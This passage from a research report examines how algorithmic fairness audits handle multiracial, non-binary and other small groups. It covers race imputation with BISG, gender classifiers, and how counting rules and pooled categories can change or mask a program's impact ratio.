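| White and Hispanic | 67.7% | 34.8% | 12.3% |
| Black and Hispanic | 67.4% | 41.6% | 16.9% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but the false-alarm rate for Black defendants varied by almost seven percentage points. Dropping a group can therefore change the program itself if it is trained on the same edited file. The gap between Black and White defendants was more stable than the rates, staying between 21 and 25 points in all six versions.

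Mickel also reports that accuracy for the "Other" group ranged from 62.3% to 65.2%. This is weak evidence of any effect, because the percentages are consistent with a test group of 69 people, where the difference would be two defendants. Every version had perfect accuracy for Asian and Native American defendants, most likely because the test data included only a handful of them.

### Reviews of gender categories

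The closest reviews for gender cover a different kind of research, on natural language processing (computing that deals with text and speech). Researchers in this field often ask whether a program associates certain jobs or traits with men or women. *Theories of “Gender” in NLP Bias Research* (Devinney, Björklund and Björklund, 2022) surveyed 176 articles on gender bias in the field. According to a summary in *Gender Trouble in Language Models* (2025), more than 93% of the articles treated gender as having two values. Only 7%, or about 12 articles, defined gender to include transgender or non-binary people, and more than half of those did not apply the definition in their analysis.

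A larger review in the thesis *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) reached a similar conclusion, reporting that most of the 304 papers it covered treated gender as binary. *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021), an earlier version of the same review, lists two resulting harms: misgendering (treating someone as a gender they are not) and erasure (leaving non-binary people out of the results). The two reviews probably include many of the same papers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent studies.

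The reasons also differ from those for race. Researchers using COMPAS had six racial groups and removed most of them, whereas those studying gender usually had only two categories to begin with. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025), a review of 189 papers from ten years of AI bias research, found that researchers often chose to study gender because large labelled datasets already existed. Many of those datasets had labels only for men and women. Jeyaraj and Delany, for instance, said they studied "only the binary genders" for practical reasons and because suitable datasets did not exist.

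Some researchers use labels that their data do not contain. Simson and colleagues examined 22 publications that used German Credit, a popular dataset of loan applicants. In ten of them, researchers reported extracting applicants' sex or gender from a column that lacks the necessary information.

Researchers who want to stop excluding small racial groups can often start by keeping the racial categories in a downloaded dataset as they are. This will rarely help non-binary people, because someone has to collect new data first.

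### Papers from 2025 and 2026

Simson and colleagues also checked papers from two major conferences in 2023. COMPAS was still among the three most popular datasets, and researchers still studied race, sex and gender far more than religion or disability. They did not check how the newer papers grouped people by race, so any evidence that the habit has continued must come from individual studies.

*Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues, 2025) analysed American mortgage applications from 2021. Applicants can report several races, but the researchers classified each person by the first race in the record, and counted anyone whose first-listed ethnicity was Hispanic as Hispanic regardless of race. In the paper's breakdown of the data, people of "2 or more" races make up 0.03%, compared with 4.9% of the US population in the Census Bureau's latest estimate.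 The main fairness graphs include only Black and non-Hispanic White applicants. Six of the paper's seven race labels cover a single race, a pooled group or missing data, and none is for multiracial applicants.

Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou (2026), in *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction*, used data on 471 clients of a charity to test whether large language models could fairly predict which homeless people would find housing. They compared only White, Black and Other clients, and men and women, "to avoid unstable estimates from small cells". Abdu and colleagues usually found less openness about such choices, but the paper does not explain who is in "Other". The remaining groups were still small. The researchers tested their models on 15% of the clients, or about 71 people. The data had about four men for every woman, so the results for women probably describe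 about 14 people.

Recent studies often define gender broadly but analyse only men and women. Urchs, Thurner and colleagues (2025), in *Are All Genders Equal in the Eyes of Algorithms?*, studied how easily people can find German professors online. They describe gender as fluid and non-binary, but compared only men and women because their data allowed nothing else. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) compares language models with official US employment figures and uses two genders because those figures cover only two. *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), on German, is also limited to two genders and acknowledges this as a shortcoming. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) labels people in a huge collection of images as male or female by appearance, and concedes that this adds to the erasure of non-binary people.

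Other researchers have included a third gender category. In *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026), language models guessed the gender of imaginary schoolchildren from their writing, and the researchers recorded each answer as girl, boy or non-binary. *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (2025) includes pronouns such as "xe" and "ze" alongside male and female words. Both studies tested how models respond to words, so the researchers could create the examples they needed, whereas someone auditing loan decisions has to find real non-binary applicants in the records.

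These papers show that the practice persists, but they are not a representative sample, so they cannot establish whether it has become less common since 2021. Recent authors often acknowledge the restriction and explain it, which seems to be a change.

### What documentation can and cannot repair

An early critique, *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019), objected that researchers treated race as a single variable with a handful of values, and called on them to describe how they had chosen and measured their categories. Mickel turned this idea into a form called CIRCSheets, which the creator or user of a dataset fills in. Several of its questions deal directly with multiracial people:

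- Could people select more than one racial or ethnic category?
- If they did, does the dataset treat them as multiracial, and which category are they in?
- Does ethnicity take priority over race?
- Who decided each person's race, and was it the person themselves?

With answers to these questions, a reader could tell whether "Black" in a table includes people who are Black and White. Providing them would take a few sentences and would fill the gap Abdu and colleagues found in 21 of 24 papers. It would also make it harder for researchers to switch categories unnoticed after seeing the results.

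Mickel developed the form in conversation with scholars of Black studies, Latinx studies and sociology. She did not test whether researchers who fill it in make better choices. Her questions cover only race and ethnicity, so a version for gender would need new ones, such as whether people could choose a non-binary option and what the researchers did with those answers.

When Mickel filled in the form for COMPAS as an example, many of the answers were "unclear". The available documents do not show whether defendants could choose several races, how multiracial defendants were classified, or whether defendants, police officers or somebody else chose the labels. The main limitation is that a form completed years later can show what information is missing but cannot recover it. The form also cannot make a group larger or adapt a two-group method to six groups.

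Simson and colleagues recommend that researchers also publish the code they used to prepare the data. Only 39% of the 280 experiments they examined had usable code. With the code and the original file, another researcher can undo the preparation and rerun the analysis with the missing groups included. For COMPAS, this would restore the Asian and Native American defendants, whose labels are still in ProPublica's file, but it would not identify multiracial defendants.

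## When software guesses a person's race or gender

Some organisations have no racial or gender labels because they never collected any. In 2014, US rules generally barred lenders from asking about race or sex, with exceptions such as mortgage applications. The rules gave prejudiced loan officers less information to act on, but they also left auditors without labels. Most US states do not ask people their race when they register to vote, according to *Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms* (2026). LinkedIn does ask its US members, but only about 6% have answered.

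Auditors who lack race or gender labels often use imputation, which means estimating those labels, to measure disparities in aggregate. They usually estimate race from surnames and addresses, and gender from first names or photographs.

### Estimating race from a surname and an address

The standard American method for guessing race is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which Elliott and colleagues published in 2009 for research on health care. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, later used it to look for discrimination in car loans. The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) sets out the calculation in full.

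BISG combines two sets of census figures. The first gives the racial make-up of everyone with a particular surname, in six categories: Hispanic, White, Black, Asian or Pacific Islander, American Indian or Alaska Native, and multiracial (some users call this last one "Multiple"). The second gives the share of each category's population that lives in a particular area. For a person with surname s in area g, the probability of belonging to category r is:

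p(r | s, g) = p(r | s) × q(g | r) ÷ the sum of the same product over all six categories

Here p(r | s) is the share of people with surname s who belong to category r, and q(g | r) is the share of people in category r who live in area g. Dividing by the sum makes the six probabilities add up to 1. The CFPB's example is a person named Smith who lives in California. A real audit would use a much smaller area, such as a few city blocks.

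| Category | Share of all Smiths | Share of the category living in California | Probability for a Smith in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 1.56% | 27.76% | 5.37% |
| White | 73.35% | 7.91% | 72.00% |
| Black | 22.22% | 6.03% | 16.61% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 0.40% | 33.35% | 1.65% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 0.85% | 7.86% | 0.83% |
| Multiracial | 1.63% | 17.52% | 3.54% |

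For the multiracial row, the product is 0.0163 × 0.1752 = 0.002856. Dividing this by the sum of the six products, 0.08061, gives a probability of 0.0354. The address more than doubles the probability because California has 17.5% of the country's multiracial adults but 12% of all adults. Even so, this Smith's estimated probability of being White is about 20 times that of being multiracial.

A Smith in California with one Black and one White parent gets the same six probabilities as every other Smith there. People usually have one parent's surname, and the census figures for an area describe the neighbours as well, so neither input indicates that someone's parents are of different races. The categories are also mutually exclusive, so if BISG gives a person a probability of 0.5 for Black and 0.5 for White, it means the person is equally likely to be either, not that they are both.

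The formula assumes that, among people of the same race, surname and place of residence are unrelated. The CFPB notes that the estimates would be less accurate if Black people called Jones were more likely than other Black people to live in a certain neighbourhood. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) points out that relatives often share a surname and live near each other. The assumption is probably weakest for the multiracial category, because it pools people with very different backgrounds. A multiracial person called Nguyen is likely to have Asian ancestry and one called Washington to have Black ancestry, and these two groups are concentrated in different parts of the country.

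### How often the guesses are right

The CFPB tested BISG on 190,435 mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 whose applicants had reported their race and ethnicity. It had already dropped about 12% of its original sample, nearly always because the applicant's surname was not on the census list.

The table shows the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that BISG gives a higher multiracial probability to a randomly chosen person who reported being multiracial than to a randomly chosen person who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing at random, and 1 is perfect. The 2009 column shows Elliott and colleagues' results, as reported in *De-Biasing the Bias* (Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues, 2024).

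| Group | AUC, 2009 | AUC, CFPB | Applicants who reported it | BISG estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.93 | 0.94 | 157,856 | 151,832 |
| Black | 0.93 | 0.95 | 11,871 | 14,262 |
| Hispanic | 0.95 | 0.94 | 11,073 | 11,516 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 0.94 | 0.97 | 8,646 | 9,567 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 0.61 | 0.68 | 248 | 431 |
| Multiracial | 0.77 | 0.68 | 741 | 2,612 |

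BISG works well for the four largest groups and poorly for the other two. It estimated three and a half times as many multiracial applicants as there were, partly because it relies on census figures for all adults, who differ from mortgage applicants. Correcting the total would not fix the low AUC, which reflects how poorly BISG identifies which applicants are multiracial. Surnames alone had an AUC of 0.71 for this group, and adding the address lowered it slightly.

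The errors grow when an auditor turns the probabilities into labels. Some practitioners assign a person to a group only if the probability is at least 80%. In the CFPB's sample, that rule would have labelled three applicants as multiracial, all of whom had reported being White, and missed all 741 who were multiracial. A 50% cut-off would have labelled 101 people as multiracial, three of them correctly. BISG similarly missed 99% of the people in the residual "Other" category in a test by Argyle and Barber, cited in *STRATA* (2025).

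Researchers who know about this weakness often leave multiracial people out of the results. *Racial and ethnic disparities in workers' compensation claims rates*, a study of claims in Washington State, estimated a probability of "more than one race" for every claimant but did not report the results because earlier tests had found such estimates less reliable. *Trends in medical debt in the United States by imputed borrower race* gave each borrower the single most probable label, a rule that would label every Smith in the California example White.

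### Using probabilities instead of labels

An auditor can avoid labels altogether and let each person count partly towards every group. The selection rate then becomes a weighted average:

selection rate of group g = sum of (probability of g × outcome) ÷ sum of (probability of g)

The outcome is 1 if a person advances and 0 if they do not. These three applicants are invented, and for simplicity only three categories have a probability above zero.

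| Applicant | Black | White | Multiracial | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | No |
| Second | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | Yes |
| Third | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 | Yes |

If the auditor gives each applicant the most probable label, the first two are Black and the third is White. The selection rates are 1/2 for Black applicants and 1/1 for White applicants, and there is no multiracial group. If the auditor uses the probabilities instead, the Black rate is (0.50 + 0.10) ÷ 1.40, or 0.43, and the White rate is (0.45 + 0.85) ÷ 1.45, or 0.90.

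For large groups, adding up the probabilities usually gives a more accurate count than using a cut-off. In the CFPB's sample, 11,073 applicants had reported being Hispanic. With an 80% cut-off, the software classified 8,314 applicants as Hispanic, a quarter too few. Adding up the probabilities gave 11,516, 4% too many.

The weighted method also produces a multiracial rate, here (0.05 + 0.05) ÷ 0.15, or 0.67. This equals the share of all applicants who advanced, two out of three, because every applicant has the same multiracial probability. Whenever that is the case, the formula returns the overall rate, no matter how the program treated the people who are actually multiracial.

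Real probabilities vary more than this, but not by enough to solve the problem. In the CFPB's sample, 682 of the 741 multiracial applicants had a multiracial probability below 10%. Even if all 741 had probabilities at the top of their ten-point bands, they would contribute only about 86 of the total weight of 2,612, or 3%. People who had not reported being multiracial would make up at least 97% of the weight in a "multiracial" approval rate calculated from this sample. An auditor who published that rate would probably conclude, with almost no evidence, that multiracial applicants fared about as well as everyone else.

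Weighted averages can mislead for larger groups too. Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2023), in *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?*, studied small-business loans and found that BISG's errors for Black Americans made racial gaps in approval look 43% smaller than they were. Errors distort estimates most when they are related to the outcome. For example, a Black borrower in a wealthy, mostly White suburb may get a low probability of being Black and also have a better chance of approval.

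Wastvedt and colleagues worked out how such errors affect measures like the true positive rate. Auditors usually cannot observe the errors, so the researchers propose assuming a range of error sizes and reporting how much the result could change. They tried this on a tool for predicting osteoporosis. When they assumed errors of 20% that were fully correlated with the tool's own mistakes, the ranges of possible false-alarm rates for all four groups overlapped, so the data could no longer establish a disparity. They consider errors that large unlikely.

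The correction also needs outside information about how common the condition is in each group. Wastvedt and colleagues could not find accurate osteoporosis rates for multiracial women or for Asian and Pacific Islander women, so they dropped both groups. An auditor who wants to correct the estimate for multiracial people may therefore need the same kind of data whose absence led to imputation.

### LinkedIn's system

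LinkedIn uses weighted averages to check its own ranking software. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which combines BISG with the answers of the 6% of members who reported their race. The system never assigns a member to a category. One team prepares the race probabilities and another holds the ranking results. Encryption lets the teams calculate group averages without seeing each other's records on individual members, and they delete the probabilities afterwards.

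This is an advantage for multiracial members, because no database permanently records them as something they are not. But it is much less useful for showing how the software treats them. In one test, the company checked whether a program ranked people too low by comparing members in neighbouring positions. Members of some of the six groups would rarely appear next to each other, so the team merged the categories into two, one for Black, Hispanic and Native American members and the other for everyone else. The description does not mention the "Multiple" category, so read literally, it puts members in that category in the same class as White members.

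A second test, of a program that recommends items to members, kept all six categories. The confidence intervals of all groups overlapped, and the company rated the bias as low. A confidence interval is a range that allows for chance variation in the sample, but these intervals did not account for BISG's own errors. Osoba and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that members with no clearly most probable category pull measured gaps towards zero. For multiracial members, the weighting would produce roughly this overlap anyway. In a separate demonstration, the company estimated the share of members in senior jobs for six racial groups, which did not include "Multiple".

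LinkedIn compared BISG's estimates with the answers of members who had reported their race. Adding first names as an input did not meaningfully improve the estimates, and leaving out location made them worse for smaller groups.

### Which aspect of race a study needs

BISG estimates which racial category a person would tick on a census form, but an audit may need the race that other people perceive. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* uses a framework by Roth to distinguish several aspects of race and match each to the questions it can help answer.

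| Aspect of race | How researchers measure it | What it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | An open question about how people see themselves | Voting, friendships, choice of neighbourhood |
| Self-classification | Boxes on a form | Population change, rates of disease |
| Observed race | Another person's judgement, on sight or after some contact | Racial profiling, discrimination at work and in housing |
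| Reflected race | "What race do most people think you are?" | Discrimination as people perceive it |
| Physical features | Skin colour, hair, shape of the face | Discrimination, economic inequality |

The 601st applicant could have a different answer in every row. They might describe themselves as mixed, tick both Black and White, look Black to a recruiter, and believe that most people take them for Latino. All four answers are valid, but Hanna, Denton and their co-authors warn that a study that measures the wrong one can misrepresent or understate a disparity.

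Some research has found that the race people identify as changes with their arrest record and class position. In an audit of policing or credit, the race a person reports may therefore partly result from the treatment the auditor wants to measure.

Under this framework, imputation is useful in fewer cases than its users often assume. If recruiters see only a name, the most relevant label is the race they infer from it, which an auditor could learn by asking them. BISG was built to predict self-reported race, but because it uses surnames, it may be a passable substitute when the groups are large.

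In the same paper, Hanna and her colleagues reject Benthall and Haynes's more radical proposal to replace official racial categories with groups that software finds by itself in patterns of segregation. They object that people would still see such groups as races, and that groups derived from housing might mean little in a courtroom or a workplace.

### Guessing gender from names and faces

Software that guesses gender often starts with a first name. The CFPB's *Preventing illegal discrimination in auto lending* describes how lenders use a public Social Security Administration database that counts males and females by first name and birth year. If 95% of people with a borrower's name and birth year are female, the borrower gets a probability of 0.95 for female and 0.05 for male.

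The two probabilities always add up to 1, which leaves no probability for any other gender. A non-binary borrower called Emily will count almost entirely as a woman. One called Alex may get probabilities closer to 0.5, but so will men and women called Alex, because the probabilities reflect how people use the name. BISG produces a multiracial rate, though a poor one. With these gender probabilities, both the numerator and the denominator of a non-binary rate are zero, so the auditor can't calculate it.

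Software that guesses gender from faces can also leave out non-binary people. *How Computers See Gender* (Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker, 2019) tested commercial classifiers from Amazon, Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft on 2,450 Instagram photographs, with 350 for each of seven hashtags that people had used for their own gender, including #man, #transwoman and #nonbinary. On average, the classifiers were right for 98.3% of women and 97.6% of men, but they misclassified transgender men as women up to 38% of the time. They were wrong on all 1,050 photographs of people who had described themselves as non-binary, agender or genderqueer, because they could answer only "male" or "female".

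The figures for men and women describe products from 2019, and current products may be more or less accurate. Better accuracy would not change the result for non-binary people, because a classifier without a non-binary category cannot classify anyone as non-binary.

Adding a third label would not reliably identify non-binary people. Schmidt and colleagues added the label "androgynous" when they measured how long men and women appear on screen in films. It covered both pictures with people of several genders and pictures that were hard for the program to classify. Neither kind of picture necessarily shows a non-binary person. A more careful design could look for people whose clothes or hair depart from the usual expectations for men and women. That would identify some non-binary people, but it would miss those who look conventional and include men and women who dress differently.

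Classifiers can also use information that has nothing to do with the person. In a 2023 study, Meister and colleagues found that background colours helped predict gender even after they removed the person from the picture.

### When imputed gender can be useful

Dong and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, argue that these failures don't rule out using imputed gender in audits. They distinguish legitimacy, which is whether software should decide a person's gender at all, from validity, which is whether the resulting statistic measures what it should.

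They also distinguish two kinds of sexism, using the writer Julia Serano's terms. Traditional sexism disadvantages women and whatever people regard as feminine. Oppositional sexism targets people who don't fit expectations about gender, including transgender and non-binary people. Traditional sexism often depends on how others perceive someone, so a non-binary person whom a street harasser takes for a woman may suffer the same abuse as a woman would.

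A guess at perceived gender can be the right measurement for some audits. If a recruiter sees only names, an auditor can compare outcomes for people whose names recruiters read as female with outcomes for people whose names they read as male. This comparison can reveal discrimination against women, even though it doesn't measure how anyone identifies.

The same audit can completely miss discrimination against non-binary people. In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 applicants, 490 are men, 490 are women and 20 are non-binary. The program advances 245 men and 245 women, and rejects all 20 non-binary people. The auditor's software classifies 10 of those 20 people's names as male and 10 as female.

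| | Actual group size | Actual selection rate | Imputed group size | Measured selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 490 | 0.50 | 500 | 0.49 |
| Women | 490 | 0.50 | 500 | 0.49 |
| Non-binary people | 20 | 0.00 | None | None |

The impact ratio for women is 1.00, and the program passes. The measured comparison between men and women is accurate, which is what Dong and Wang mean by validity. The 20 rejections lower both rates by only one percentage point, and nobody looking at the table would notice them.

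### Objections to predicting gender at all

Many transgender scholars and researchers in computing think that nobody should build or use such software, and Dong and Wang agree with most of their reasons. The most direct reason is that wrong guesses harm people. Calling someone a man or a woman when they are not is an insult, and it can be dangerous when the authorities act on it. The scholar Os Keyes has warned of automated gender checks at public toilet doors.

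People can object even to a correct guess, because it treats gender as something outsiders can read from a face or a name, regardless of what the person says. Keyes calls a trans-inclusive system that defines people's gender without their consent "a contradiction in terms". Software can also make expectations about gender harder to change. People can argue with an acquaintance who misjudges them, but a classifier keeps the same boundary between men and women until its developer changes it.

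Gautam and colleagues (2024) also argue against guessing real people's gender from their names. Besides the ethical problems, they argue that names do not match gender exactly, that researchers confuse different aspects of gender, and that checking the guesses requires people's own answers anyway.

Dong and Wang reply that a practice can be illegitimate and still produce a true measurement, and that refusing to measure also harms people. If an employer has no data on gender and will not collect any, imputation may be the only way to find out whether it underpays women. They point to the CFPB, whose imputed racial data helped it pursue discrimination in car lending. Companies and politicians who wanted to limit the agency's powers attacked the method as statistically invalid. A rule that imputation is never valid would help people who don't want discrimination investigated.

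They accept imputation only under strict conditions. There must be no reasonable alternative, such as asking people or linking the file to records in which they have stated their gender. The auditor should define the label narrowly, for example as the gender that recruiters perceive from a name on a CV, and test the guesses against recruiters' judgements. The results should be group averages based on probabilities, and should never be used to make decisions about individuals.

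The argument is convincing for comparisons between men and women when the decision-maker sees much the same information as the software. It is weaker when the software has only a name and the manager knows the employee personally. Dong and Wang also ran no tests, so how closely an imputed gap matches the real one still needs to be checked in each case, ideally against people's own answers for at least part of the group.

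Their conditions would also rule out many current uses. An employer that already sends applicants a form can add a gender question with a non-binary option, so it has little excuse for guessing. Dong and Wang want researchers to develop separate methods for detecting discrimination against transgender and non-binary people. Until such methods exist, an auditor who wants a selection rate for non-binary applicants has to ask applicants their gender.

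## How counting rules change an audit's result

Even when applicants report their own race and gender, an auditor has to decide which rows of the results table they belong in. There are five main ways to count someone who fits more than one row, or none.

| Counting rule | What the auditor does | Where a Black-and-White applicant appears |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | Leaves the group's records out of the analysis | Nowhere |
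| Residual group | Pools everyone whom the named categories do not cover | In "Other", with people of different backgrounds |
| Allocation | Assigns people to one existing category by a rule | In the Black row or the White row |
| Stand-alone group | Reports a separate category | In a row such as "Black and White" or "two or more races" |
| Overlapping count | Counts people in every category to which they belong | In both the Black row and the White row |

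Most of these rules also apply to gender. An auditor can leave non-binary applicants out, put them in "Other", assign them to men or women, or give them their own row. An overlapping count helps less often, because a person who is neither a man nor a woman doesn't belong in either existing row.

### The same decisions under each rule

Suppose a program has screened 1,250 applicants, who each ticked White, Black or both (the figures are invented).

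| Group | Applicants | Advanced | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White alone | 1,000 | 500 | 0.50 |
| Black alone | 200 | 76 | 0.38 |
| Black and White | 50 | 26 | 0.52 |

The auditor calculates the impact ratio for Black applicants and compares it with the four-fifths benchmark of 0.80.

| Counting rule | Black selection rate | Reference rate | Impact ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
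| Exclusion | 76/200 = 0.380 | White, 500/1,000 = 0.500 | 0.760 | Fails |
| Allocation to Black | 102/250 = 0.408 | White, 500/1,000 = 0.500 | 0.816 | Passes |
| Allocation to White | 76/200 = 0.380 | White, 526/1,050 = 0.501 | 0.759 | Fails |
| Overlapping count | 102/250 = 0.408 | White, 526/1,050 = 0.501 | 0.814 | Passes |
| Stand-alone group | 76/200 = 0.380 | Black and White, 26/50 = 0.520 | 0.731 | Fails |

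A residual group would give the same ratio as a stand-alone group here, because "Other" would contain only these 50 people. The program made the same 1,250 decisions in every row, but whether it passes depends on how the auditor counts 4% of the applicants.

The results differ because the rate of a merged group is a weighted average:

pooled rate = (n₁ × r₁ + n₂ × r₂) ÷ (n₁ + n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups and r₁ and r₂ are their selection rates. The larger group has more influence on the combined rate. The 50 Black-and-White applicants make up 20% of the combined Black group but less than 5% of the combined White group. They raise the Black rate by 2.8 percentage points if the auditor counts them as Black, but raise the White rate by only 0.1 points if the auditor counts them as White.

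A decision about one applicant can change the audit's result. If the auditor counts the 50 multiracial applicants as Black, the program passes with a ratio of just 0.80 if it advances 24 of them, and fails with 0.792 if it advances 23. An overlapping count, which includes them in both groups, changes from a pass to a fail at the same point. If the auditor counts them as White, the program fails however many it advances, because the ratio would be only 0.798 even if it rejected them all.

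To avoid having the same 50 people on both sides of the comparison, the auditor can compare everyone who ticked Black with everyone who did not. The ratio is then 0.408/0.500, or 0.816. The auditor can also give each of the 50 a weight of one half in each group. The group sizes then add up to 1,250 again, but the ratio is 0.790 and the program fails.

The stand-alone group produces the lowest ratio because it has the highest selection rate and so replaces White applicants as the reference. The other 1,200 applicants are then compared with a group of only 50. If the program had advanced 24 of those 50 instead of 26, White applicants would be the reference again and the ratio for Black applicants would return to 0.76. An auditor who chooses White applicants as a fixed reference in advance avoids this jump and can still report the stand-alone group, with a ratio of 1.04.

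### When the multiracial group fares worst

Now suppose the program advanced only 14 of the 50 Black-and-White applicants, a rate of 0.28, and everything else stayed the same.

| Counting rule | Lowest impact ratio | Group with that ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | 0.760 | Black |
| Allocation to Black | 0.720 | Black, including Black and White |
| Allocation to White | 0.776 | Black |
| Overlapping count | 0.735 | Black, including Black and White |
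| Stand-alone group | 0.560 | Black and White |

The program fails under every rule, but only counting Black-and-White applicants as a separate group shows that they fared worst. Excluding them gives the same ratio as when the program advanced 26 of the 50. If the program had advanced 84 of the 200 Black applicants, it would have passed under exclusion with a ratio of 0.84, even though the ratio for Black-and-White applicants would still have been 0.56.

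The stand-alone group gives the lowest figure in both examples because every rate under the other rules is either one of the three original rates or a weighted average of them, and so cannot lie outside their range. Merging or dropping groups from the most detailed list can raise the lowest impact ratio or leave it unchanged, but never lower it. A company that wants a favourable result therefore has a reason to prefer a short list.

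### Masking in a pooled group

A residual group can hide a low rate completely. Suppose 150 Asian applicants join the pool, and the auditor combines them with the 50 Black-and-White applicants as "Other".

| Group | Applicants | Advanced | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 150 | 90 | 0.60 |
| Black and White | 50 | 14 | 0.28 |
| "Other" | 200 | 104 | 0.52 |

The pooled rate is 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.28 = 0.52. "Other" has a higher rate than White applicants, so a reader would probably conclude that the program treats multiracial people well. With separate rows, Asian applicants would be the reference group and Black-and-White applicants would have an impact ratio of 0.28/0.60, or 0.47. Even if the program had rejected all 50 Black-and-White applicants, "Other" would have had a rate of 0.45, which is 0.90 of the White rate.

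This is called masking, and it can happen in any broad category. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Movva and colleagues of programs that predict patients' risks. The programs' performance often varied more within four commonly used ethnic groups than between them.

Masking is even more likely for non-binary people because they are so few. An auditor could expect about 14 non-binary people among 10,000 applicants. Adding them to a group of 5,000 women could change the women's selection rate by at most 0.3 percentage points.

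An auditor can prevent masking by publishing how many people in each original group applied and how many advanced. Readers can then apply any of the five rules themselves. They cannot work out the separate rates from the 52% for "Other".

### Labels for training and labels for evaluation

Developers may use group labels to train a program, and auditors use them to evaluate it. The grouping that works best in training may not show most clearly how the program treats people. Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022), in *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*, studied the two uses separately with 2018 US census data from California. The tasks were yes-or-no predictions, such as whether someone has a high income, has a job or travels more than 20 minutes to work. The researchers tested an ordinary neural network and five algorithms designed to reduce unfairness, running each test five times.

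In one experiment, they compared three ways of handling people whose race was "Other" during training.

| Condition | What happened to people in "Other" during training | Closest counting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | They formed their own group | Residual group |
| Redistribute | Each got the race of the person with the most similar record | Allocation |
| Ignore | The researchers left them out | Exclusion |

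The researchers then measured how accurate each version was for people in "Other". For predicting employment, Separate was often the most accurate. For predicting income, no version was consistently the most accurate, and Redistribute was more accurate than Separate with two of the algorithms. Two other algorithms could not run under Ignore, because they cannot make predictions for a group missing from the training data.

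This experiment is only indirect evidence about multiracial people. In the 2000 census, 97% of the people who chose "Other" as their race also said they were Hispanic, according to earlier research cited by Wang and colleagues. They also warn that an allocation rule other than copying the race of the most similar record might perform differently. The experiment does show that developers cannot assume in advance which treatment will be the most accurate, but it does not establish which rule an auditor should use for the published result.

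A second experiment varied how finely the training data divided Asian and Pacific Islander people. The algorithms learned from one combined group, from two groups, or from more than ten, such as Hmong and Cambodian. Whatever the training labels, the researchers measured the largest difference in true positive rates between the detailed groups. The most detailed training labels did not always produce the smallest difference. For travel time, the smallest difference, 0.03, came from an algorithm trained with two groups. This may be because an algorithm with only a few examples of a group learns the quirks of those examples instead of general patterns.

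Wang and colleagues recommend using both knowledge of the groups and tests of what works to choose group labels for training. For evaluation, they generally recommend using the most detailed groups available, adding error bars for small groups, and also reporting results for the larger groups they belong to. Ten of the 26 popular fairness algorithms they checked worked only with two-valued attributes such as "White" and "non-White". Developers who use one of these ten have to merge groups, but auditors can still report results for each group separately.

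They also tested whether data on similar people could make up for a lack of data on a small group. They trained the neural network on one group at a time, always with the same number of records, and tested it on Black women. This table gives the AUC in percent, where 50 is no better than guessing.

| Task | Trained on Black women | Trained on Black men | Trained on White women | Trained on White men |
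|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 75 | 75 | 77 | 76 |
| Public health coverage | 74 | 73 | 71 | 72 |
| Travel time | 67 | 64 | 63 | 59 |

For predicting income, it hardly mattered whose records the program learned from. For health coverage, training on a mixture of Black men and White women worked nearly as well as including Black women. For travel time, the mixture was not enough, although the results were noisy. Records of Black people and White people might similarly help a program make predictions for people who are both, but this would need testing for each task.

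Lee, Antonio and colleagues (2025) also found that training with broad groups can leave differences among narrower ones. In *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes*, they trained a program on the COMPAS data with a penalty for unequal predictions between Caucasian and non-Caucasian defendants. The average predictions for the two groups moved closer together, but differences remained among more detailed ethnic groups. An auditor who used only the two training groups would have missed those differences. When the researchers applied the penalty to the detailed groups and to gender, the averages became more similar across all of them, but the predictions became somewhat less accurate.

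Using more detailed groups in training does not always give better results, however. Alloula and colleagues trained 306 models on images and text, using four methods for reducing bias and many different groupings. Some groupings gave worse results than no correction. They built the bias into their data deliberately, but modelled it on a real case in which a program that read chest X-rays performed better for one sex. Balancing the numbers of men and women in the training data did not help, because the program had learned to associate disease with chest drains and heart-monitor wires, which were not equally common in men's and women's X-rays. In a test set balanced for these objects, it performed equally well for both sexes.

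If an auditor finds a gap for multiracial or non-binary people, the developer needs to find its cause before retraining the program with those labels, because labels that help detect a gap may not help to fix it.

### How the largest gap behaves as groups are added

With more than two groups, auditors often summarise the results in one number, the largest gap:

largest gap = highest group rate − lowest group rate

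The largest gap between groups can also be measured for true positive rates. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (Xian, Wan and Zhao, 2025), a study of predictions by large language models, defines it as the maximum of |P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b, Y = 1)| over all pairs of groups a and b. Here Y = 1 means that the person is qualified, though the paper numbers the outcomes differently. Grazioso and colleagues defend using the largest gap with the philosopher John Rawls's argument that a system is only as acceptable as its treatment of the most disadvantaged group.

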